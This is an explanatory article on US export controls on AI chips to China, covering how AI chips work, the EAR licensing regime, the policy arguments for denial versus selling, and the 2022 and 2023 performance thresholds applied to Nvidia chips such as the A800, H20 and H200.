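# US export controls on AI chips and the proposal to criminalise technology transfer to Chinese AI development

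## What are AI chips, and how does US export control law work?

Since October 2022 the United States has required a government licence to sell its most capable AI chips to China. AI chips, such as Nvidia's H200, are processors built to do the large volumes of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. The licence requirement is a form of export control, the branch of law that requires sellers to get permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. US officials have revised the chip rules almost every year, most recently in November 2026. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced in January 2025 would go much further, banning nearly all exchange of AI technology and research with China and punishing Americans who take part.

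### What an AI chip does

A large AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. To produce an output, a computer turns the user's input into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer. Training sets the weights. The computer runs a batch of examples through the model, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, works out which way to move each weight to reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly. It repeats this with new batches until it has processed trillions of words of text.

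Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition, and most of the calculations can run at the same time because they don't depend on each other's results. An ordinary processor has at most a few hundred powerful cores, suited to varied instructions. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the most common kind of AI chip, has thousands of simple arithmetic units that work at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw video-game images, which requires the same sort of arithmetic.

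One chip is still far too slow to train the largest models, which had reached 10^25 training operations by 2023. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, about the rating of Nvidia's H100, would need 10^10 seconds, or roughly 317 years. Ten thousand of them would need less than twelve days if they divided the work perfectly. In practice they take longer, because each chip works on its own share of the data or the model and all of them must exchange results before the next step can begin. The links between chips therefore matter almost as much as the chips. When US rules first covered Nvidia's A100 in 2022, the company made a version for China, the A800, with the link slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

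Running a finished model takes much less arithmetic per request than training, but it demands a lot of memory because the chip has to reread the model's weights for each piece of text it generates. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. An H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so storing the model takes fifteen of them. This is why AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed right beside the processor to feed it data quickly, and why a company with millions of users needs large numbers of chips long after training ends. The industry calls all this computing power "compute".

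### Who makes them

Nvidia and AMD, both in California, design most of the AI chips sold outside China but own no chip factories. Their engineers design the circuits with specialised software, much of it from US firms such as Cadence. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the chips on silicon discs called wafers. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply the high-bandwidth memory. TSMC or a specialist contractor then mounts the processor and memory together, a step called advanced packaging. Server makers, many of them Taiwanese, install the packaged chips in machines that commonly hold eight each.

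The factories in turn depend on a few equipment makers. ASML, in the Netherlands, builds lithography machines, which use light to project circuit patterns onto the wafer. It is the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet machines needed for the finest patterns. Applied Materials and other US firms make tools for other stages, such as laying down thin films and etching them away.

China has its own chip designers and manufacturers. Huawei sells the Ascend line of AI chips, and SMIC is the best-known Chinese chip manufacturer. Both have relied on foreign suppliers, and some experts cited by the Congressional Research Service regard high-bandwidth memory as a key chokepoint for Chinese production.

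AI chips designed by US companies are made in Taiwan and may never enter the United States, so a control that applied only to shipments leaving US ports would miss most of the trade.

### The statute, the agency and the regulations

The chip rules are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which deals mainly with "dual-use" items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021) also describes other US export laws, including the Arms Export Control Act, which covers weapons. Under ECRA's *Statement of policy* in the U.S. Code, the government is to use export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy", and only as far as necessary either to further US foreign policy or to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential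 to the detriment of US security.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, exercises these powers through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). ECRA exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposal and wait for comments, as BIS notes in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). Most of the big chip rules have therefore been "interim final rules", which take effect first and collect comments afterwards. The November 2026 rule was in force three days after BIS filed it for public inspection. BIS does not always draft the rules itself. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits that rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

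An exporter has to establish whether an item is "subject to the EAR", meaning that BIS has jurisdiction over it, and if so, whether the transaction needs a licence. Many items subject to the EAR don't need one, because the requirement depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

BIS keeps a catalogue, the Commerce Control List, which gives each entry a five-character code. AI chips fall under 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. Whether a chip counts as 3A090 depends on its speed and related measures. The first digit of the code gives the broad category (3 for electronics, 4 for computers), and the letter gives the type of item (A for equipment and components, D for software, E for technology). "Technology" here means only the information needed to develop, produce or use an item, so the plans for a 3A090 chip have their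 own entry, 3E001.

BIS sorts destination countries into groups. The most important for AI chips is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China, and for export purposes China includes Hong Kong, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Macau is not in the group, so the chip rules name it separately. The rules also treat a company as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the chips are going to its subsidiary in Dublin.

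Whether an export needs a licence can depend on who will receive it. The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and individuals that US officials reasonably believe are involved, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send a listed party the items specified in its entry, which can include goods that anyone else in the same country could buy without one. One weakness of the list is that it applies by name. Huawei was already listed when it sold Honor, its budget smartphone brand, to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS did not list Honor, which resumed dealing with US suppliers. In September 2025 BIS extended the list to any company that listed parties own by half or more, but it suspended the change that November,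 and the suspension now runs to 10 January 2027.

When a transaction needs a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, and the outcome depends largely on the licence review policy, the standard that officials apply to that class of application. Officials grant the licence unless they find a problem if the policy is a presumption of approval, and normally refuse it if the policy is a presumption of denial. Case-by-case review falls between these and gives officials the most discretion. The October 2023 rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) used all three, with a presumption of denial for most AI chips bound for D:5 countries and a presumption of approval for most other destinations that needed a licence. A government can therefore loosen or tighten a control a great deal without changing the list of controlled chips. BIS did this for some chips bound for China in January 2026, with its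 *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

### Four ways to move a controlled item

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets out the scope of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), defines "export" to cover more than shipping goods abroad.

- An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, in any manner. Emailing a controlled chip design to Taiwan counts. If goods pass through one country on the way to another, the export is to the final destination.
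- A reexport is a shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another.
- An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use inside a single foreign country. The item may only cross the street, or stay where it is while its owner puts it to a new purpose.
- A deemed export happens inside the United States, when someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, which broadly means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. The law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Conversation is enough, and so is letting the person look at equipment, if the look reveals the technology.

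Deemed exports concern only knowledge, so a Chinese citizen working in a Californian data centre can operate a controlled server without an export taking place, provided the work reveals no controlled technology or source code. The EAR do not cover information that is already published or that arises from fundamental research intended for publication.

### One server, from California to China

Suppose a California company designs a chip that meets the 3A090 thresholds. One of its engineers is a Chinese citizen on a work visa. If a colleague shows that engineer the controlled design files, the company has made a deemed export to China and needs authorisation. When the company sends the finished design to a factory in Taiwan, it makes an ordinary export of technology.

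Jurisdiction is less obvious at the manufacturing stage. US-origin items stay subject to the EAR wherever they go, but a chip made in Taiwan does not become a US-origin item just because it was designed in California. An older rule covers foreign goods containing US parts, but only if those parts make up more than 25 per cent of the goods' value for most destinations, including China, or more than 10 per cent for a few heavily sanctioned countries. A Taiwanese server full of Taiwanese-made chips could fall below the threshold.

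The foreign direct product rule closes the gap by basing jurisdiction on how the chip was made. Under Part 734, a foreign-made AI chip falls under US jurisdiction if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the chip is the direct product of specified technology or software that is itself subject to the EAR. This chip meets that condition because its design came from California. The second is that the chip comes from a plant in which a "major component", meaning any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, is the direct product of specified US technology or software. One such machine is therefore enough, and advanced chip factories have many.

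The second route reaches further. A chip of the same speed from the same Taiwanese factory would still be subject to US law even if a Shanghai firm had designed it without American staff or blueprints. BIS used this logic against Huawei in 2020, when it extended the rule to foreign firms that used US technology, software or equipment to make chips for the company.

A Taiwanese manufacturer now builds eight of the chips into a server and sells it to a reseller in Malaysia, which counts as a reexport. In the October 2023 version of the rules, the foreign direct product rule for AI chips covered only goods bound for certain country groups, none of which included Malaysia. The rule now applies worldwide, and Morrison Foerster point out that BIS kept this scope in November 2026 when it discarded much else. The server is therefore under US jurisdiction as soon as it is built, without anyone having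 to prove that it was meant for China.

Until 19 November 2026, selling AI chips to Malaysia required no licence in practice, as long as neither the buyer nor its parent company had its headquarters in a country such as China. BIS then imposed a licence requirement on sales to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), citing the risk of diversion (sending an item to an unauthorised destination or user). Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets reporting conditions.

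If the reseller passes the server to another firm in Kuala Lumpur, it makes an in-country transfer. If it ships the server to a buyer in China, a D:5 country, it makes a second reexport and needs a licence under the review policy for that chip. If the buyer is on the Entity List, a further licence requirement applies. The Malaysian reseller is itself responsible for meeting these requirements, though it has no American owner and may never have dealt with an American. Complying with Malaysian law is not a defence under the EAR.

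The US can have legal jurisdiction over chips abroad without being able to inspect them. BIS officials working abroad undertake to respect the host country's laws as far as possible, and a Malaysian court, for example, has no general duty to enforce US regulations. BIS can cut a foreign firm off from US technology by adding it to the Entity List or temporarily banning exports to it, and that threat probably accounts for much of the compliance BIS gets overseas. Breaking the rules can also bring fines and, for wilful violations, prison.

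The reseller could also keep the server in Malaysia and rent it to the Chinese buyer over the internet. No hardware then crosses a border, and from 2009 BIS took the view that selling computing capacity this way was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November 2026 rule restricts this option by requiring a licence for chips going to data centres that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of compute.

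### Dates

The chip rules have changed repeatedly since 2022, although the basic legal concepts behind them have changed little. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, for example, sorted the world into three tiers and would have required licences to export AI chips almost anywhere. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The text stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another eighteen months.

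| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS issues the first broad controls on AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment for China. |
| October 2023 | BIS rewrites the chip thresholds to catch Nvidia's modified chips and extends the licence requirement to more countries. |
| December 2024 | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment to the controls, and 140 organisations to the Entity List. |
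| 15 January 2025 | BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and some model weights. |
| 16 January 2025 | BIS publishes the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, under which chip factories must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips. |
| 29 January 2025 | Senator Hawley introduces a bill to ban most AI exchange with China. |
| 13 May 2025 | The Commerce Department announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. |
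| 8 December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved customers in China. |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS publishes a new licence review policy, with case-by-case review for some AI chips bound for China. |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access through foreign data centres, requires licences for five more countries and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. |

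## Why does the United States restrict China's access to AI chips?

Supporters of the chip controls have different goals. The Commerce Department's stated purpose is to keep advanced computing away from China's armed forces. Many officials also want to hold back Chinese AI in general so that the United States stays ahead, and some observers hope that a lead will give American developers time to deal with dangerous models. Nvidia and several Trump administration officials have argued instead for letting China have enough American chips to stay dependent on them.

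### Keeping chips from the Chinese military

The official justification has been military from the start. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that began the controls, the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Advanced chips and supercomputers improve weapons design, military planning, intelligence work and surveillance.
2. China's government is using them for these purposes.
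3. Under its policy of "military-civil fusion", China removes barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces, so a seller often can't tell where a product will end up.
4. The United States should therefore control sales to the whole country, and not only to known military buyers.

The claim about military usefulness covers two technologies, simulation and AI. Supercomputers can simulate how a nuclear warhead or a hypersonic missile will behave. American worries about this are older than the AI boom, and in 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put four Chinese organisations on the Entity List over supercomputers that it linked to nuclear explosive activities. In 2022 BIS mentioned the use of AI for faster military decisions, autonomous electronic warfare systems, and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. By November 2026 it was more concerned with how large models might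 be used, including for cyber-espionage, disinformation and developing weapons of mass destruction.

Evidence for the cybersecurity rationale was still thin in spring 2026. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that AI could substantially increase China's ability to break into computer systems, but called the risk "more hypothetical than realized". Lohn, who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, described one campaign in which a Chinese attacker combined about twenty Anthropic AI models to attack real victims. Chip controls do little to prevent this kind of attack, because the attacker used an American company's product.

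The claim about military-civil fusion is the argument for extending a ban on military customers to the whole country, and it has held up better. Naming dangerous buyers doesn't reliably stop them. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, cites a Reuters report that two universities close to the People's Liberation Army, both already on the Entity List, bought servers from the US company Super Micro.

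Even a ban on the whole country can't leave the Chinese military without AI chips, because the military can take first pick of whatever chips China has. In April 2026, Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned that November, argued that China already had more than enough computing power for the uses Washington fears. That is probably right for any single weapons programme, but it is less convincing for work in which quantity matters. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who was interviewing Huang, replied that a million automated hackers would be much more dangerous than a thousand. The controls might therefore still limit how much the military can do with AI, which depends on China's total computing power.

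### Staying ahead

Three weeks before the first chip rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, publicly adopted the broader aim of holding back Chinese computing in general. He told a technology conference that the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", on which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). On ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*, Kevin Wolf, who formerly ran export controls at the Commerce Department, called the speech a "transformational document".

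The older policy also went beyond strictly military concerns. According to CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), officials blocked transfers that would weaken the American advantage in commercial technologies with possible military applications. Sullivan dropped the idea that an advantage could be big enough. Under the older sliding scale, a chip several generations old could be sold because the United States had newer ones. If the aim is the largest possible lead, officials need a reason other than a chip's age to allow its sale.

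The argument for restricting chips to preserve the US lead in AI has three premises: AI progress depends heavily on compute, compute is where the United States and its allies are furthest ahead, and export controls can keep that gap open. If all three are true, denying China chips is the most effective way to stay ahead. Feith, a former senior director for technology on the National Security Council, made this case to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026. Feith said that China has world-class engineers, enormous energy resources and a government willing to back strategic industries, but that compute is its "principal chokepoint".

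According to Feith, Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and Huawei's newest still lags the H100, which dates from 2022. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that US production in 2026 would be equivalent to about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, compared with 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei. Feith favours strict controls and chose these figures to support his case, but even Huang accepts the general picture. In the interview with Patel, he said that Nvidia's chips were better and that the United States had a hundred times as much compute as anywhere else.

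Huang disputes what follows from this, arguing that China has enough electricity to make up for weaker chips by running more of them. Extra electricity only helps, however, if China has enough chips to use it. Huang also said that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips. If each Huawei chip does a fifth to an eighth of the work of a B300, the Institute for Progress estimate implies between 310,000 and 1.3 million actual chips, so the two figures are closer than they look. Huang's count is still high, but the bigger problem is that it doesn't account for how much less work each chip does.

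His argument about algorithms is stronger. He said that most advances in AI have come from smarter methods rather than raw hardware, and that Chinese researchers are very good at finding such methods, partly because they are short of compute. Lohn put Chinese models only about half a year behind the leading American ones, despite a gap in chip production of at least forty to one. The models are this close partly because Chinese companies also use imported, smuggled or rented chips and train on the outputs of American models. More compute evidently doesn't improve models proportionally, but it does help, and a better algorithm is more useful to a company that has more chips to run it on.

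Neither Sullivan nor Feith said how large a lead would be enough. Feith thought the lead mattered for political reasons as much as military ones. Feith argued that AI lets a government track and coerce individuals to a degree that twentieth-century tyrants could not, and that Beijing would both use such systems and export them. Someone who accepts this argument has a reason to want all Chinese AI to be worse, including at companies with no connection to the army.

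### Why chips and not data, talent or algorithms

Officials also chose chips because they are much easier to keep from a rival than the other ingredients of AI. Data can be copied perfectly at almost no cost, and a Chinese company can collect text from the public internet much as an American one can. Researchers can publish their algorithms or take them to a new job. Huang estimated in Fortune (2025) that about half the world's AI researchers are in China. Sullivan planned to attract more talent to the United States, which is sensible but doesn't hinder the researchers who stay in China.

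A chip, by contrast, is a physical object. Only one buyer can own it, an inspector can count it, and nobody can email a copy. Chips also go out of date, so a country that can no longer buy new ones falls behind even if it keeps its old ones. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, so small-scale smuggling makes little difference.

The supply chain also depends on very few firms, such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and nearly all of them are in the United States or in places that cooperate with it on security. A government that can persuade or compel perhaps a dozen companies can influence most of the world's supply of advanced compute, whereas no small group of companies controls access to mathematics.

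Chips are still not easy to control. They are small for their value, which attracts smugglers, and a Chinese company can rent one in another country and use it remotely. Compute is fairly clearly the easiest input to restrict, but Huang rejects the separate claim that it is the most important.

### Time to deal with dangerous models

Some people instead want a lead because they think AI itself may be dangerous, whoever builds it. A new model may have harmful abilities before anyone has built defences against them. A developer well ahead of its rivals can hold such a model back while others prepare, but one with a competitor close behind will find that hard to justify. If chip controls keep the competitor further behind, the developer can more easily justify waiting.

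Patel raised a version of this argument with Huang, using the recent example of Anthropic's Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic withheld it from general release for a time and gave selected American companies access so they could fix their own systems first. Patel said that if a Chinese company with more compute had reached that level earlier and deployed its model widely, the result would have been very bad.

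How much the extra time improves safety is less certain. Lohn pointed out that repairs are easier to write than to install, and that installation is slow because many systems can't simply be switched off and restarted. Meanwhile, attackers can study a published repair, work out which flaw it fixes and attack everyone who hasn't updated. AI helps them do this faster. An American lead in finding flaws could therefore give China a large supply of intrusion tools.

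The leading developer also has to use its lead to be cautious, and the race with China is a common argument against doing so. David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser and now co-chairs the president's science council, objected in July 2026 to a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," Sacks wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). On that view, safety rules threaten the lead, and the lead is never large enough to allow slowing down for safety.

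Critics of exclusion also argue that it makes everyone less safe. A Chinese government that thinks the United States is trying to hold back its economy has more reason to spend heavily on its own chips and less reason to accept limits on its models. They say China will eventually have dangerous models with or without controls, and safety will then depend partly on agreements between the two countries. When Patel pressed him about cyberattacks, Huang similarly said that the way to solve the problem was dialogue with China and its researchers.

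Events in autumn 2026 partly test this objection. In September, with the controls in force, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). On 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department announced its restrictions on remote access. China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures (Global Times, 2026, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*).

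Three days after the announcement, Trump and President Xi Jinping still met in Shenzhen. They agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). So the controls don't prevent agreements in principle, though they may prevent stronger ones. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists mistrust and competition among the obstacles to cooperation. Chip controls add to both, but the two countries have plenty of other reasons for mistrust.

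### The case for selling

The main alternative to denial starts from the fact that China is one of the world's largest markets for computing. Huang's version of the argument, in the interview with Patel, comes to this:

1. Chinese developers will write software for whatever chips they can get, and half the world's AI developers are in China.
2. Moving software from one kind of chip to another takes time and money, so early choices tend to last.
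3. If American companies can't sell in China, Huawei gains the customers and scale it needs to improve, and Chinese models come to run best on Huawei chips.
4. Chinese companies give many of those models away, so other countries will adopt them and buy the chips that suit them.
5. The United States should therefore sell China good chips, while keeping the best and the most for itself.

Huang argues that programmers tend to stay with a chip platform, and cites their decades of loyalty to x86, the design behind most PC processors, and to Arm, which dominates phones. Nvidia has a similar advantage in CUDA, the software that developers use to program its chips. Huang also thinks similar policies drove American telecommunications equipment makers out of most of the world, and he sees this as a warning. He told Patel that the day a leading model from the Chinese company DeepSeek comes out first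 on Huawei hardware will be "a horrible outcome for our nation". He said in Fortune that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero by October 2025.

Several officials have taken a similar view. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said of the race with China that "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). Sacks said the United States will have won if American technology makes up about 80 per cent of global compute in five years, MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions* reported in June 2025. But he saw "good arguments" for withholding leading-edge chips from China and thought the real mistake would be to restrict sales to the rest of the world, according to Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition*.

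One argument for the restrictions is that selling chips to China gives it computing power it can't make for itself. This is true if Huawei already sells every chip its factories can produce, because each Nvidia chip then adds to China's total. If Huawei could make many more chips but lacks customers, each Nvidia chip sold in China replaces a Huawei one, and Huawei loses revenue. The production estimates that Feith cites suggest that Huawei is selling all it can make, at least for now, as do Chinese AI executives' public complaints about shortages. Patel noticed that Huang seemed to contradict himself by claiming that Chinese buyers preferred Nvidia's chips because they were better, yet did just as well without them. Huang answered that people take the only choice they have, which is true but doesn't show that they do equally well with it.

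There is also little sign that selling chips to China would make it dependent on American suppliers. Patel pointed out that China bought Teslas and iPhones for years and still built its own electric cars and smartphones. Feith adds high-speed rail, solar panels, batteries and drones, which China came to dominate or supply for itself without comparable American export controls to push it. Beijing seems well aware of the risk of relying on a supplier that could cut it off in a crisis. Chinese companies held back when the Trump administration loosened the chip rules in December 2025, and Lohn told the commission the following April that they had not bought any of the newly permitted chips.

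Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, made a more commercial objection in its *EMERGENCY POD*. He argued that these sales mostly benefit Nvidia, while American AI companies face a powerful new competitor for limited chip production and pay higher prices.

The argument is stronger for third countries. A data centre operator in Indonesia who can't get Nvidia chips may well turn to Huawei, and Feith too wants American technology to dominate markets outside China. But even there, a large share of the chip market guarantees less than Sacks's target implies. According to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, China has concentrated on spreading cheap, nearly state-of-the-art models that anyone can download. Those models can run on American chips, so a country could buy all its hardware from Nvidia and still run its public services on Chinese AI.

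### Different aims, different thresholds

A chip rule has to set how powerful a chip must be before it needs a licence. Each of these aims ties that threshold to a different factor, and the factors don't change together.

| Aim | Where the threshold belongs | What else the rules need |
|---|---|---|
| Deny chips to military users | At the level that weapons and intelligence work requires | Checks on buyers and uses, with room for harmless civilian customers |
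| Slow all Chinese AI | As low as officials can enforce | Limits on total quantity, rented compute and chipmaking equipment |
| Gain time for safety | Low enough to delay the most dangerous models | Developers who actually use the time |
| Keep buyers dependent on US chips | Just above the best chip China can make in quantity | Easy sales to third countries, and a threshold that rises as Huawei improves |

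Sacks and Feith disagreed about selling the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, though they could have agreed on every technical fact about it. In July 2025, as the administration prepared to let sales resume, Sacks called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and said the United States should compete with Huawei for the market, according to *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025). Feith criticised the decision because the H20 has fast memory, which makes it useful for running models on a large scale.

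When a Chinese company trains its models on Nvidia chips rented in a Malaysian data centre, the data centre counts as a success by Sacks's measure because it adds to the American share of global compute, but anyone trying to preserve a lead would see it as a loophole in the controls. In the speech in which he set the 80 per cent target, Sacks also called for a large gap in compute between the United States and China.

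The November 2026 rule also has mixed aims. BIS wrote that it would undermine the ability of companies from China and other countries of concern to train advanced models, which suggests an aim of slowing Chinese AI generally. But BIS justified the rule by citing military and intelligence use, which fits the purposes that ECRA allows. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media or products in an online shop, because these don't pose the same threat. The exemption makes sense if the concern is military, but much less sense if the aim is to limit China's total compute, because a company that can rent chips abroad for its recommender system can use its chips at home to train models.

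## How do the rules decide which chips need a licence?

BIS decides whether a chip needs a licence mainly by its theoretical speed. Its first test, in October 2022, combined a chip's arithmetic speed with the speed of its links to other chips. A year later BIS dropped link speed from the test and began measuring arithmetic speed per square millimetre of silicon. It has since added controls on memory and factory equipment, and a rule for chips whose real speed the manufacturer can't easily check.

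### The October 2022 test

Under the first rule, a chip needed a licence for China if it met both of these conditions:

1. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it was working on, came to 4,800 or more.
2. It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting both directions and leaving out its connections to memory.

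Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, so a plain count of operations would depend on which length the manufacturer chose to advertise. Multiplying by the bit length mostly cancels this out. Nvidia's A100, its leading AI chip of 2020, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying the number of trillions by the bit length gives 4,992 in both cases. The A100's links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. BIS evidently set both thresholds to cover the A100.

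The rule included the second condition because training a large model depends on fast links between chips. But the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia avoided it by slowing the A800's links to 400 gigabytes a second. It then slowed the newer H100's links from 900 to 400 and sold the chip in China as the H800. The rule also counted a chip's ordinary connection to the rest of the server, but that only brings the total to 464 for the A800 and 528 for the H800. Neither chip lost any of the arithmetic speed that matters for AI.

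Slower links between chips were a mild handicap, because programmers can give each chip more work between exchanges or keep it calculating while data is in transit. DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Bureau of Industry and Security later acknowledged that chips outside the 2022 controls could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability" (*Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025).

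### The October 2023 test

The replacement ignores links altogether and uses two numbers:

- Total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bit length
- Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

TPP is close to the speed figure in the 2022 test. Most AI arithmetic consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, and TPP follows the industry convention of counting this as two operations. It excludes the speed gained from sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. Nvidia's data sheets often include that gain, so the H100's advertised 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second counts as only about 989 trillion.

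A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. BIS added density because chipmakers could easily avoid a limit on speed alone by making smaller chips. If Nvidia cut an H100 design into quarters, each quarter would have a TPP of about 3,950, well below 4,800, and a customer could buy four. But each quarter would have the same density as the full chip. Only silicon with modern three-dimensional transistors counts towards the area, so a designer can't lower the density by adding cheap, older silicon.

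For chips that companies design or market for data centres, the rule created two tiers:

- The upper tier covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and any with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.
- The lower tier covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92. It also covers those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

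Exporters needed a licence to send upper-tier chips to China, and BIS would normally refuse it. They could send lower-tier chips without an individual licence if they notified BIS in advance and BIS didn't object.

Under the lower tier, a company can in practice freely sell a single-die data-centre chip only if its TPP is below 2,400. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 avoids the tier only if its density is below 1.6, which takes more than 1,500 square millimetres of modern silicon. The largest die that standard lithography machines can print is 858 square millimetres.

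The table shows the results of both tests for Nvidia chips, including chips released after 2022, based on Nvidia's specifications. Speeds are for 16-bit numbers without sparsity. The B200, from the Blackwell generation, has two very large dies. Nvidia hasn't published their exact area, so the B200's area and density are estimates.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | TPP | Links (GB/s) | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | 2022 test | 2023 test |
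|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 826 | 6.0 | Controlled | Controlled, upper tier |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | 826 | 6.0 | Not controlled | Controlled, upper tier |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | 814 | 19.4 | Controlled | Controlled, upper tier |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | 814 | 19.4 | Not controlled | Controlled, upper tier |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | 814 | 2.9 | Not controlled | Not controlled |
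| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | 814 | 19.4 | Controlled | Controlled, upper tier |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 1,800 | about 1,600 | about 22 | Controlled | Controlled, upper tier |

The H200 scores the same as the H100 because it uses the same processor. It has more and faster memory, but neither test measures memory. The H200 still needs a licence for China, although since January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security has reviewed applications for it case by case, within separate performance limits.

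BIS exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming chips, if their TPP was below 4,800. Exporters could still send such chips above that limit to China after notifying BIS. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* described this requirement as applying to a small number of high-end gaming chips. One was Nvidia's RTX 4090, with a TPP of about 5,285. Within a few months Nvidia had a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

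### Why the H20 stayed below the line

Nvidia announced the H20 in November 2023. It uses the H100's large die with most of the arithmetic capacity missing, which is wasteful but keeps its density low enough to pass the test. Its TPP of 2,368 is just under the 2,400 threshold, and its density of 2.9 is under the threshold of 3.2. Nvidia left the links at their full 900 gigabytes a second because the new test no longer included link speed. The H20 also has 96 gigabytes of memory that the processor can read at 4 terabytes a second, compared with 80 gigabytes at 3.35 terabytes a second on the H100.

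The H20 is a poor substitute for the H100 in training, because it would take nearly seven H20s to match one H100's arithmetic. Running a finished model depends more on how fast the chip can reread the weights, which helps the H20.

A model with 70 billion weights at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read all the weights about 57 times a second and the H100 about 48 times, so for a single user the H20 could produce text almost a fifth faster. Each piece of text takes roughly two operations per weight, or 140 billion in all, so producing 57 pieces a second takes about 8 trillion operations. The H20 can perform 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which leaves about 97 per cent of its arithmetic capacity idle.

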